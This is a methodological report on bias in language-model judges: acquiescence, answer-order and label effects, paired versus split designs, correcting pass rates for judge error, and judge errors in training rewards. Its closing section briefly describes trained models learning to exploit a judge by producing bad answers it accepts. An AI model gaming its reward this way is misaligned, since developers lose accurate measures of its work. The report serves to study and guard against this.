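Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the response scale on half of the items instead of rewriting them. They didn't test this, but Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tried something similar on judges. Seven models scored outputs such as summaries and chatbot replies against the same criteria, first with the highest number as the best score and then with the lowest. On the summaries, Gemma 4 31B gave the same score 98 per cent of the time when it repeated a rating, but 81 per cent of the time after the scale changed direction. Agreement was more than two percentage points lower after the change than with simple repetition in 30 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark.

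Averaging the two directions usually brought scores closer to human ratings or correct labels than a single rating did. But a second rating in either direction might help by reducing noise. The researchers therefore compared averages of two ratings, using four open judges on five benchmarks. Mixing directions was not clearly better than both same-direction averages in any of the 20 judge-benchmark combinations. On one benchmark, Gemma's mixed average was 2.8 points more accurate than two ordinary ratings but only 0.2 points more accurate than two reversed ones. The reversed scale worked better for that judge, and mixing seems to have helped by including it rather than by cancelling a bias.

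Cancellation requires the lean to be the same for both kinds of item. *Measuring single constructs by single items* calls this assumption improbable for people but argues that researchers still need balanced items to separate agreement from content. If the lean is *b*₁ on ordinary items and *b*₂ on reversed ones, the quality estimate is wrong by

(*b*₁ − *b*₂) / 2

The ratings of 4.5 and 2.5 fit a quality of 4.0 with a lean of +0.5 on both statements. They fit equally well with a quality of 3.7 and leans of +0.8 on "accurate" and +0.2 on "contains errors". The developer cannot tell which is right from those two ratings alone, and would need outputs of known quality, or several pairs of statements to see whether the estimate changes. The models tested by Braun and Parikh changed their lean with the wording of the question, so judges could realistically lean unequally too.

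If a judge's bias toward agreeing is constant, averaging its acceptance rates under two opposite wordings gives the rate it would have without the bias. But when the judge calls the same output both correct and incorrect, the developer still has to decide whether to release it. Asking each question about a different half of the outputs would also give the right average, but it would hide the individual errors.

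Balanced statements don't show where the lean comes from, either. The estimate *b* combines a preference for an answer word, a preference for a position and verdict attachment. All three cancel in the average if they are equally strong under both wordings, but each still affects individual replies. In Huang's experiments, GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost unbiased on a balanced pair of yes/no questions but showed strong verdict attachment when it answered with letters. An estimate of *b* near zero therefore applies only to the answer format that produced it.

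## Split-ballot and counterbalanced designs applied to models

Surveys usually need a split ballot to compare two wordings, because people remember their first answer. Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*, cite work suggesting that people need at least 20 minutes between two related questions to forget their first answer. A model needs no such gap if each question starts a fresh conversation, so it can answer every wording of every item.

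### Paired and split comparisons

Suppose a judge assesses 1,000 outputs under wording A and again under wording B, accepting 74 per cent with A and 70 per cent with B. These invented counts show how the verdicts overlap.

| | Accepted under B | Rejected under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted under A | 650 | 90 | 740 |
| Rejected under A | 50 | 210 | 260 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The 860 outputs that got the same verdict twice don't show which wording makes the judge more willing to accept. McNemar's test therefore uses only the other 140. If the wordings were equally favourable, about 70 would change in each direction. The test statistic is

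(90 − 50)² / (90 + 50) = 11.4

Chance alone would exceed 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time, so the difference is statistically significant.

In a split ballot, the judge would assess 500 outputs with A and the other 500 with B. If the acceptance rates were again 74 and 70 per cent, the usual test for two separate groups would give

*z* = (0.74 − 0.70) / √(0.72 × 0.28 × (1/500 + 1/500)) ≈ 1.4

This falls short of the usual threshold of 1.96, so the same four-point difference is not significant.

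The paired design's main advantage comes from comparing verdicts on the same output rather than from using twice as many calls. With only 500 outputs and 1,000 calls, it would still yield about 45 changes in one direction and 25 in the other, for a significant statistic of 5.7. A split ballot would need 5,760 outputs to match the strength of the original paired result. Some outputs are much easier to accept than others, and a split ballot gives no way to tell whether one half happened to get more of the easy ones. Pairing removes this uncertainty, and it helps whenever a judge's two verdicts on the same output agree more often than chance.

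A split ballot cannot show how often a judge contradicts itself, because the judge sees each output under only one wording. If it accepts 74 per cent of outputs under wording A and 70 per cent under wording B, anywhere from 4 to 56 per cent of its verdicts could change with the wording. A counterbalanced design measures this by asking both questions about every output. Suppose B is the negation of A and, out of 1,000 outputs, the judge answers yes to both questions for 90 and no to both for 50. The inconsistency rate is then 14 per cent, and the lean towards yes is 2 points, half the difference between the acceptance rates. McNemar's test shows whether the lean differs from zero.

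Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, had ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, judge 600 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to difficult exam questions against reference answers. The design was paired, with every version of the prompt applied to every answer. Changing the level of detail in the prompt altered 2.5 per cent of verdicts on average and barely affected accuracy, but false acceptances fell from 81.3 per cent of the judges' errors with the shortest prompt to 52.4 per cent with the longest. The exact shares are uncertain because the judges averaged only about 21 errors per 600 answers and the "correct" verdicts came partly from the judges' own consensus.

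### One model as one respondent

Calling one model 1,000 times samples that model's possible answers, which helps to measure its randomness but doesn't show how other models would respond. In survey terms, the model is still one respondent, whereas a pollster who interviews 1,000 people can generalise to a population.

Treating repeated calls as new respondents can make a weak result look strong. Suppose a judge assesses 100 outputs under two wordings, A and B, and accepts nine only under A and five only under B. McNemar's statistic is 1.1, which is not significant. If the developer calls a nearly deterministic judge ten times per question and counts every reply separately, the nine and five become 90 and 50, and the statistic rises to 11.4 even though the extra calls add almost no new information.

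The remedy is to average the repeated judgements of each output and then compare the averages across outputs. Tjuatja and colleagues did this with their survey questions, testing the average change across questions instead of counting every reply separately. The item is then the unit of inference, and the result generalises to similar items given to the same model. Outputs that respond to the same prompt are not fully independent either, so a careful analysis would treat them as a group.

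A claim about models in general would require a sample of models, and it is unclear what that sample should contain. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, treated each of 17 models as an individual and left out Cronbach's alpha and factor analysis because both need a properly constructed sample of individuals. Testing many models from the same few families would not solve the problem, since Bhatt and Ivanova found that related models often lean the same way.

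### When to use a split ballot

A split ballot is still the right choice when one judgment could influence the next. This can happen if a judge has memory that carries over between conversations or grades many outputs in a single prompt. In the second case, the developer should randomly assign whole batches to wordings and treat the batch as the unit of analysis. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* describes a study of this kind of influence, in which researchers had GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 rate a suspect's guilt either once or twice in sequence and compared the final ratings between the two conditions.

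Human raters usually need a split ballot too. Jung and colleagues had 150 people answer original and reworded questionnaire items in the same session, and acknowledged that memory could have affected the results even though other questionnaires separated the two versions.

Judging each output under both wordings gives more information per call than a split ballot, which uses one wording per output. Cost is therefore a reason to choose a split ballot when judging an output a second time costs more than judging a new one. For example, a service that already judges every output once can run a split ballot at no extra cost by choosing the wording at random for each output.

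### Counterbalancing order and labels

Counterbalancing means using each order and labelling equally often, as Huang did, to cancel out constant preferences. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, tested this on a June 2023 version of GPT-4. They showed the model three sets of items, such as countries, and asked which of the last two was closer to the first. They varied five features of the prompt:

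- letters or symbols as labels
- the order of the labels
- the order of the sets
- whether the question asked for the "closer" or the "farther" set
- whether the model had to explain its answer

Each of the five features had two versions, which made 32 prompts for each of 180 triplets. GPT-4 chose the first option 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for an unbiased model. It also preferred the label B to C. Replacing the letters with symbols nearly removed the label preference but raised the share of first choices from 54 to 73 per cent.

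Telling the model that the order and labels were random made almost no difference to GPT-4. In Llama 3.1, it turned a preference for the first option into a stronger preference against it.

A majority vote across all 32 prompts removed the bias, with each set winning about half the time. The design almost guarantees this result, since a model that always picked the first option would give each set 16 votes. Better evidence comes from a version with single words, where voting also improved accuracy against a rough measure of similarity in meaning. When a model acts as a judge, a tied vote would be a useful warning that its verdict may depend on the layout.

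The order of the options can also change a model's answers on rating scales. Jung and colleagues gave models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality, then reversed the options so that they ran from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Qwen 2.5 7B gave the same answer in both orders to only 19 per cent of the sexism items, about what random choice would produce on a five-point scale, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 28 per cent of the racism items. Most models kept at least 75 per cent of their answers when only the punctuation at the end of the prompt changed, so randomness explains little of the change under reversal.

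Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, found a similar effect in six open judges that scored chatbot replies, stories and summaries. The prompt described each score from 1 to 5, and the researchers rotated the descriptions so that each score appeared equally often in each position. A judge with no position bias would therefore choose each position 20 per cent of the time. On the summaries, Gemma 3 27B chose the last position 31 per cent of the time and the first 12 per cent, while GPT-OSS 20B preferred the first. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) recommends listing scores from highest to lowest, but a fixed order is unlikely to suit judges with opposite preferences.

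Averaging over ten orders brought the scores closer to human ratings, mainly for strongly biased judges. Averaging over three orders gave 70 per cent of that improvement, and five gave 87 per cent. Repeating a single order ten times gave only 8 per cent, because the judges ran at temperature zero and mostly returned the same scores. Randomly chosen orders worked about as well as perfectly balanced ones, so a developer doesn't need an elaborate design. Telling the judges to ignore the order had almost no effect, as in Brucks and Toubia's experiment.

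### Averaging over several wordings

Prompt wording is harder to counterbalance than response position. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), judges chose the better of two responses under each of two similar prompts. GPT-4o-mini reached the same majority verdict with both prompts on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini on seven. Ten questions are too few for a precise estimate, but verdicts changing that often would matter to anyone relying on a single prompt.

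*Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes rewriting survey questions in 6 to 20 ways and averaging the answers. This makes the result depend less on any one wording, but it doesn't remove a bias that all the wordings share. Twenty versions of "Is this answer correct?" could all favour yes, so the set also has to include reversed questions, as in balanced keying.

An average can also hide how much the wording mattered. In *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, Crainic, Yee and Koh propose listing the reasonable prompts a researcher could have used and analysing how much the results vary across them. A developer could report a judge's lowest and highest acceptance rates across wordings along with the average.

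### Questions that replace agree/disagree

A developer can avoid agree/disagree statements, rather than balance them, by asking *item-specific* questions, whose answer options describe the quality being measured. For example, "How would you rate your health?", with options from "excellent" to "bad", replaces "Do you agree that your health is excellent?" Item-specific questions contain no statement to agree with. Their answers are also easier to interpret, because someone who disagrees with "I am generally happy" might be unhappy or might be happy all the time.

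Saris and colleagues compared the two types in the European Social Survey. Their measure of quality is the share of variation in the answers that comes from the opinion itself:

*quality* = *reliability* × *validity*

Reliability is the share of variation in answers that is not random error. Validity is the share of the remaining variation that comes from the opinion rather than from a habit of using the response format. Quality is the product of the two. For one question about immigration, reliability was 0.85 with item-specific answers and 0.74 with a five-point agree/disagree scale. Validity was 1.00 and 0.65, so quality fell from 0.85 to 0.48. Across the two immigration experiments, which covered 23 countries, average quality was 0.76 to 0.89 for item-specific questions and 0.21 to 0.51 for agree/disagree questions.

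The advantage disappeared when people didn't know the answer. For example, they gave poor answers in both formats when asked how often doctors keep the whole truth from patients. Saris and colleagues also warn against relying on balanced statements, because these place people who agree with everything near the middle of the scale, whatever their actual views. In Meyer and colleagues' study, models that gave the same number for every item also ended up near the middle.

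Instead of being asked to agree or disagree that "the answer is accurate", a judge could be asked "How many factual errors does the answer contain?" Experiments with models suggest that this kind of change can help, though they compared graded scales with yes/no questions rather than with agree/disagree statements. In *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* (Lu, Zhang and Wang, 2025), five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, played survey respondents and assessed 213 news headlines.

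| Format | Headlines classed as positive (%) |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 (very negative) to 6 (very positive) | 39.9 |
| "Is this headline positive?" | 23.2 |
| "Is this headline negative?" | 59.3 |
| Letters K and L for positive and negative, balanced | 24.6 |

The models favoured "no" in the yes/no questions, so reversing the question raised the share of positive verdicts by 36 percentage points. Using neutral letters as the answer options did not bring the result into line with the ratings. Compared with human judgments, the ratings showed no clear overall bias, while the letter answers were too negative. The same models supported 74.5 per cent of value statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option", on a scale from 0 to 10, but 60.7 per cent when they answered yes or no.

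Graded scales have their own biases. The models in *Measuring the Machine* preferred "somewhat important" to "moderately important", although the two mean nearly the same thing. The numbers on a scale can also affect ratings. When Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges rated the toxicity of sentences from −3 to 3, their ratings were too high by an average of 0.31 points, after conversion to a seven-point scale. The judges may have treated zero as "neutral" rather than "moderately toxic". Longer prompts that explained the numbers reduced the error.

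In a *forced choice*, the model picks between descriptions instead of accepting or rejecting one. Okada (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, assigned personalities to nine models and had them choose between statements that were about equally flattering. Their answers were less distorted towards what sounds good than their answers on ordinary rating scales, and still mostly matched the assigned personalities. In another persona study, *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026), every significant relationship in GPT-5.4's answers kept the same direction when ratings replaced a three-way choice.

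Counterbalancing is still necessary despite these results, because most of the models Braun tested picked the first option far too often when they had to choose between two labels. A judge forced to choose between two faults will also report one even if the output has neither, so the options must include "no fault".

Open questions avoid giving the model a statement to judge or a list of options to choose from. *Survey Response Generation* (2025) uses a second prompt to check whether an open answer expresses a preference for exactly one permitted option, much like Huang's transcription of free-text replies. Developers can also use open questions to check individual facts, as in Chain-of-Verification. But an open answer may not contain a verdict. *GYROval* (2026) cites a spot check in which five of six free-text replies from GPT-4 about cultural values took no side. Its review also found disagreement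 over whether restricting answers weakens or strengthens the preferences models express.

### A minimum audit of a judge prompt

A developer can check a yes/no judge with 2,000 calls:

1. Collect 400 outputs with known verdicts, half correct and half incorrect, including some that are hard to judge.
2. Ask "Is this answer correct?" and "Is this answer incorrect?" about each output, once with the instruction to answer "yes or no" and once with "no or yes". Use a fresh conversation each time.
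3. Ask one of these four versions again, to measure random variation.

This makes five calls per output. If about 14 per cent of verdicts change between the two questions, as in the example above, the audit will estimate the difference in acceptance to within about 4 percentage points. The margin is about 5 points when the correct and incorrect outputs are analysed separately. Detecting smaller effects requires more outputs rather than more repeats.

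The developer should first compare how many verdicts changed when the question was reworded with how many changed when the same question was repeated. If the two numbers are similar, wording has little effect on the verdicts for these outputs. Otherwise, the true positive and true negative rates, averaged over the two answer orders, help identify the problem.

| True positive rate when the question is reversed | True negative rate when the question is reversed | Likely explanation |
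|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | Lean towards yes |
| Rises | Falls | Lean towards no |
| Falls | Falls | The judge misreads the reversed question |
| Stays about the same | Stays low | Leniency, or errors the judge can't detect |

If the judge leans toward one answer, the developer can choose the wording whose errors do less harm, or try an item-specific scale. If the judge misreads the reversed question, keeping the ordinary one is safer. If the judge is lenient, the developer needs stricter instructions or a better judge. If both rates rise, the reversed question works better.

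Answer order needs a separate check. If the judge outputs "yes" more often when that option comes first, the developer can randomise the order. This prevents a systematic error in the average, but individual verdicts still depend on chance. For important decisions, it is better to ask in both orders and have a person review the outputs where the verdicts differ.

Measuring verdict attachment requires all eight of Huang's combinations of question, letter and order, which adds 3,200 calls for 400 outputs. GPT-5.6-Luna's results showed that this is worth doing if the judge will answer with letters.

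A developer who picks the best of several wordings should test it on new outputs, because it may have scored best on the first set by chance. The developer should also repeat the audit from time to time, because a model's biases can change under the same name, as Claude Sonnet 4.6's did in Huang's tests.

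## How wording and leniency distort model-graded scores

The usual score is a *pass rate*, the share of a model's outputs that a judge accepts. Developers use it to choose between models, so a small error can change their choice. If they know the judge's true positive and true negative rates, they can work out how far off the pass rate is.

### The pass rate and the true rate

Call the model that writes the outputs the *generator*, and let *θ* now stand for the share of its outputs that are correct. The judge accepts most of the correct outputs and some of the incorrect ones. With TPR and TNR for the true positive and true negative rates, the pass rate is

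*p* = *θ* × TPR + (1 − *θ*) × (1 − TNR)

Suppose a judge accepts 96 per cent of correct outputs but rejects only 25 per cent of incorrect ones. A generator that is right 80 per cent of the time gets a pass rate of

0.80 × 0.96 + 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.918

One that is right 90 per cent of the time gets

0.90 × 0.96 + 0.10 × 0.75 = 0.939

The ten-point gap between the generators has shrunk to 2.1 points. The shrinkage factor is *Youden's index*,

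*J* = TPR + TNR − 1

which is 0.21 for this judge. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts correct and incorrect outputs equally often.

A lenient judge doesn't inflate every score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect judge overrates weak generators and underrates strong ones. This judge's scores are too high for generators that are right less than about 95 per cent of the time, and slightly too low for those above that.

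Solving the formula for *θ* gives the correction:

*θ* = (*p* + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Epidemiologists have used it since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. For the first generator it gives (0.918 − 0.75) / 0.21 = 0.80, which is the correct value.

Dividing by 0.21 also multiplies the sampling error by almost five. With 1,000 outputs from each generator, the observed gap of 2.1 points has a margin of error of about 2.3 points. The corrected gap is 10 points, with a margin of about 11. The correction restores the size of the gap but doesn't strengthen the evidence for it. If people had labelled the same outputs, the margin would have been about 3 points.

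If a judge accepts everything, its scores cannot be corrected. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that reported no failures in one batch of work by transaction agents. Without human labels, nobody can put a limit on the true failure rate from that figure alone.

### How rewording moves the score

If a new wording changes the two rates by ΔTPR and ΔTNR, the pass rate changes by

Δ*p* = *θ* × ΔTPR − (1 − *θ*) × ΔTNR

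The invented judge from the start of this report had rates of 90 and 60 per cent when asked "Is this answer correct?", and 70 and 80 per cent when asked "Is this answer incorrect?". The table shows the pass rates it would give two generators.

| Question | Generator right 80% of the time | Generator right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| "Is this answer correct?" | 80 | 85 |
| "Is this answer incorrect?" | 60 | 65 |
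| Average of the two | 70 | 75 |

The grader's bias towards yes shifts both scores by 20 points and leaves the gap at 5, so the comparison still holds if both generators are graded with the same question. But if a developer rewords the grading prompt between two releases, the better generator could score 65 where the worse one had scored 80.

Balanced keying cancels the lean in the last row, but the scores are still 10 and 15 points too low, and the gap between them is still half its true size. The remaining error occurs because the judge struggles to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones.

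A wording that changes only the judge's true negative rate shifts the pass rates of weak generators more, because they have more incorrect outputs. If stricter instructions raised the first judge's true negative rate from 25 to 45 per cent, the two pass rates would fall from 91.8 and 93.9 per cent to 87.8 and 91.9 per cent. The gap between them would nearly double, from 2.1 to 4.1 percentage points, without any change in the generators.

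### Leniency in practice

*Judging the Judges* (Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) includes an early estimate of leniency. Eleven language models and two string-matching rules graded nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions against reference answers. The researchers assumed that a judge gives the right verdict with probability *P*c and otherwise marks the answer correct with probability *P*+, so a *P*+ above 0.5 indicates leniency. *P*+ was 0.69 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.90 for Llama 3 70B and 0.99 for Llama 2 70B. Of the eight judges for which they published estimates, only JudgeLM 7B fell below 0.5.

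A judge with a high *P*+ can still reject most wrong answers if its *P*c is also high. Under the same assumptions, the true negative rate is *P*c + (1 − *P*c)(1 − *P*+). Llama 3 70B had a *P*c of 0.87, so it would have rejected about 88 per cent of wrong answers. Its leniency affected only the 13 per cent of cases it did not otherwise judge correctly. It also had a reference answer to compare with.

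In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students, then had the same models classify each piece of feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the generators and found 86.5 to 95.4 per cent of it valid. Most of the judges accepted more than 96 per cent of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25 per cent of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5 per cent of the invalid feedback but accepted only 83.8 per cent of the valid feedback, the lowest share of any judge.

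A judge that accepts 96 per cent of valid feedback and rejects 25 per cent of invalid feedback would give the weakest of the six generators, GPT-4, a pass rate of 93.2 per cent and the strongest, Claude 3 Opus, 95.0 per cent. That is a gap of 1.8 points, when their true rates differ by 8.9. The problem is hard to see in overall accuracy because only about 7.5 per cent of the feedback was invalid, so a judge that accepted everything would be right more than 92 per cent of the time.

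Jain and colleagues call this an "agreeableness bias", but they used only one wording, so acquiescence and leniency would look the same. The prompt also listed "valid" before "invalid", and its worked example began with an item labelled "valid", either of which could have encouraged acceptance.

### Votes, vetoes and regression

Jain and colleagues compared several ways of combining the 14 judges. Each of the first four errors in the table is the largest across the six labelled generators. For the last, they left out each generator in turn, estimated its true rate from the other five, and averaged the errors.

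| Method | Error (points) |
|---|---|
| Worst single judge | 17.6 |
| Majority vote | 14.8 |
| Majority vote after data repair | 4.8 |
| Four-vote veto after data repair | 2.8 |
| Regression on human labels | 1.2 |

The worst single judge put one generator's rate at 75.2 per cent when it was really 92.8. Leniency did not cause this or the other largest errors. About 10 per cent of the verdicts were missing because judges had garbled the required format, and recovering some of them removed most of the majority vote's error.

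The veto rejects feedback if at least four of the 14 judges call it invalid. This raised the true negative rate from 19.2 per cent under majority voting to 30.9 per cent, and the true positive rate was 95.5 per cent. More votes could not have helped much, because at least a quarter of the invalid feedback got past every judge. The method also needs human labels, which the researchers used to find that four was the best threshold.

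The regression applies the pass-rate formula to every pair of judge and generator at once. It fits 42 unknowns (14 true rates, 14 true positive rates and 14 true negative rates) to 196 observed pass rates, with a penalty for departing from the human labels. Without any labels, its error was 15.8 points, because a high pass rate can come from either a good generator or a lenient judge. With labels for one generator, it matched the best vote, and with labels for four or more, even its worst run beat the best vote.

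Still, the test was fairly easy, because five of the six generators had true rates between 92.8 and 95.4 per cent. Guessing each generator's rate as the average of the other five, without using the judges, would have given an average error of 2.3 points. The regression halves that error, which is useful but a smaller improvement than it makes over the votes.

### Error rates that depend on the generator

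The regression assumes that a judge has the same two rates for every generator. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) tested this assumption on multiple-choice exam questions. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B with the final answer letter removed, and decided whether it led to the correct answer. These are the results for Gemma 4 judging biology questions.

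| | Gemma 3 12B (%) | Qwen 2.5 7B (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6 | 71.8 | +4.8 |
| True positive rate | 74.6 | 97.5 | −22.9 |
| True negative rate | 43.5 | 55.3 | −11.8 |
| Raw pass rate | 66.7 | 78.2 | −11.5 |

The judge accepted far fewer of Gemma 3's correct answers, so Gemma 3 scored 11.5 points behind even though it was the better generator. Correcting both scores with the rates measured on Qwen widened the deficit to 21.8 points, because a shared correction divides the gap by *J*, here about 0.53. With Mistral Large as the judge, the same correction widened the deficit from 12.7 to 33.0 points. The confidence intervals for all four estimates excluded zero, so each would have looked like strong evidence that the weaker generator was better.

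The task may explain part of the difference. Both judges accepted 74.6 per cent of Gemma 3's correct biology answers, which suggests that they rejected many of the same ones. Some of those answers may have contained little reasoning once the letter was removed. Rejecting them would be reasonable, but it would distort the comparison just as much.

Measuring the rates separately for each generator removed the confident error but left intervals about a hundred points wide. Fiedler had more success with PPI++. It starts from the human labels for a generator and adjusts them by the difference between the judge's pass rates on new and labelled outputs, giving that difference less weight when the judge is poor. On biology, it put the right generator ahead, but by about 14 points instead of 4.8. On mathematics, where the generators were almost equal, it came close to the true difference.

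A judge's preferences are hard to predict from who made it. Here a Gemma judge was harsher on a Gemma generator, but Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues found in *Play Favorites* (2025) that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own outputs and those of related models, even after controlling for human quality ratings. Models also accept their own errors more often than those of other models, which breaks the assumption of constant rates. An audit of one generator's outputs is therefore a weak basis for correcting another generator's score.

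### Confidence intervals and the cost of labels

A corrected score is uncertain because the outputs are a sample and because the judge's rates are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues combine both in a standard error:

SE = √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² × TNR(1 − TNR)/*m*₀ + *θ*² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁] / *J*

Here *n* is the number of outputs that only the judge has graded, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct outputs that people have labelled. If the first judge grades 1,000 outputs from the generator that is right 80 per cent of the time, and people have labelled 100 incorrect and 100 correct outputs, the 95 per cent margin is about 19 points in each direction. With a judge whose rates are 90 and 70 per cent, the margin would be about 9 points.

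If people instead labelled 200 of the generator's outputs chosen at random and ignored the judge, the margin would be between 5 and 6 points. Lee and colleagues worked out when using a judge is better than relying on human labels alone. If the judge's two rates are equal, both must exceed about 85 per cent, even with unlimited outputs to grade and a generator that is right half the time. None of the seven judges they tested on people's preferences between chatbot replies qualified, though Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. GPT-4.1 mini qualified on an easier set of comparisons.

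The judge is more attractive if the same set of labels can be used for many generators. The correction allows this even when the generators differ in quality, as long as the judge's rates stay the same. That assumption failed in Fiedler's biology test.

Most of these difficulties don't arise with good judges. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to classify pairs of items from different reviewers of scientific papers as similar or not. On 164 labelled pairs, its rates were 87.1 and 96.8 per cent, so the correction multiplied sampling error by only 1.2.

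### When rankings survive

If a judge has the same two rates for every generator and *J* is above zero, a better generator always has a higher expected pass rate. Even a very lenient judge will then rank the generators correctly, given enough outputs. In the trivia test by Thakur and colleagues, the best judges' scores were up to 5 points off. Mistral 7B agreed with people much less often, yet its ranking of the nine models had a correlation of 0.98 with theirs. A rule that only checked whether the answer contained the reference text reached 0.99. But the nine models ranged from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, and models are easier to rank when the differences between them are large.

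A small difference in the rates can change a close ranking. With the first judge, the generator that is right 90 per cent of the time loses its lead if the judge accepts 93.7 per cent of its correct outputs instead of 96 per cent. To have the same effect, the true negative rate would have to rise from 25 to 46 per cent, because this generator produces few incorrect outputs. A judge's rejections of correct outputs can therefore affect a ranking of strong generators more than its leniency does.

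Lee and colleagues tested how often a judge could reproduce the human ranking of six older chatbots. They repeated the test on 100 random splits of the data, normally using 10 per cent of the human labels for the correction.

| Judge | Exact order, raw scores (%) | Exact order, corrected scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 | 37 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 40 |
| GPT-4.1 | 86 | 46 |
| GPT-4.1, with 40% of labels | 61 | 75 |

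Applying the same correction to every chatbot cannot change the order of their scores, so the gains for the first two judges imply that these judges' rates differed between chatbots. GPT-4.1's raw ranking was already good, and correcting it with few labels added more error from noise than it removed from bias.

Agreement between judges is only partly reassuring, because they can make the same mistakes. *LLMEval-Fair* (2025) found rank correlations of at least 0.847 when three judges scored the same 1,300 samples. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found that when judges disagreed with people, they tended to do so on the same comparisons, and that a majority of five judges did no better than the best one. It also cites an analysis in which people agreed with a unanimous verdict from twelve judges only 60.6 per cent of the time.

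*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) shows that if a judge favours longer answers, its choices alone cannot reveal whether the longer answers were better, so collecting more comparisons would not help. Separating the judge's preference for length from the quality of the answers requires some trusted labels or control over how the answers look. Among the fifteen judges in that study, the preference for length was strong in cheap models and absent in the most capable ones.

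### Agreement between judges and self-reports

Developers sometimes check a judge model against another automatic measure rather than against people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) reports a case in which this check would have misled them. Each of 25 models answered 300 questionnaire items about its own habits, such as refusing requests or adding disclaimers. Three judge models then rated 2,500 of the models' replies to ordinary requests, and 151 people rated 300 of the same replies.

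For "responsiveness", roughly how far a model adapts to the user and engages with the request, the models' descriptions of themselves correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. Acquiescence is unlikely to explain this gap, since about half of the original questionnaire items were reversed and the rating statements varied at random between ordinary and reversed wording. The length and formatting of the replies did not explain it either. Models may share an idea of what a good assistant is like and apply it to themselves and to one another.

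The evidence is thin, however. The difference between the two correlations was barely significant (p = 0.04) in a single test that did not correct for the other comparisons, and the other four traits showed no clear difference. Judges also agreed fairly well with people on responsiveness, with a correlation of 0.59. Contreras treats the result as suggestive, but it is still a reason to estimate a judge's error rates from human labels, since labels from another model could contain the same errors.

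### Training on a judge's verdicts

A judge's errors have a different effect when its verdicts are used as training rewards. In one common method, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) shows that a constant rate of false acceptance cancels out in this comparison. The remaining training signal is proportional to *J*, which is 1 minus the sum of the two error rates. The first judge would therefore provide about a fifth of the signal that a perfect judge would, but still in the right direction.

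This helps to explain why training can work with a mediocre judge. Plesner and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters on medical, legal and financial tasks, using various judges to apply the rubrics. On the full set of medical tasks, the largest model scored 0.46 after training with Grok 4.20 as the judge and 0.45 with the much cheaper Gemma 4 26B. GPT-OSS 20B agreed with the reference judges more closely than Grok did, yet training with it gave a score of only 0.37. Training with the weakest judge left the smallest model well below its untrained score, and the 8-billion-parameter model also ended up worse when it acted as its own judge.

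Plesner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which they randomly corrupted coding test results. Error rates of up to 20 per cent lowered final performance by about one point. Random errors are the mildest kind because a model cannot learn to cause them, whereas it can learn to produce a certain kind of bad answer if a judge always accepts it.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested such systematic errors on arithmetic tasks. Consistently rejecting some correct answers had much the same effect as random noise, but consistently accepting some incorrect ones had effects ranging from lower final performance to complete collapse. Judges tend to make the second kind of mistake, at least on tasks like the student feedback, where all 14 accepted some of the same invalid comments. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) quotes a caveat from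 the research on noise tolerance that "real verifiers have asymmetric errors and persistent biases".

The September 2026 results cover some systematic error, since the judges were real models with whatever biases they had. But three other language models scored the trained models, and these could share the judges' biases. Plesner and colleagues did not test whether the trained models had learned to exploit the judges, and they measured the judges' accuracy on a fixed set of responses. A judge's true negative rate could fall during training as the model finds errors that the judge accepts, so a developer would also need people to label outputs from the trained model.
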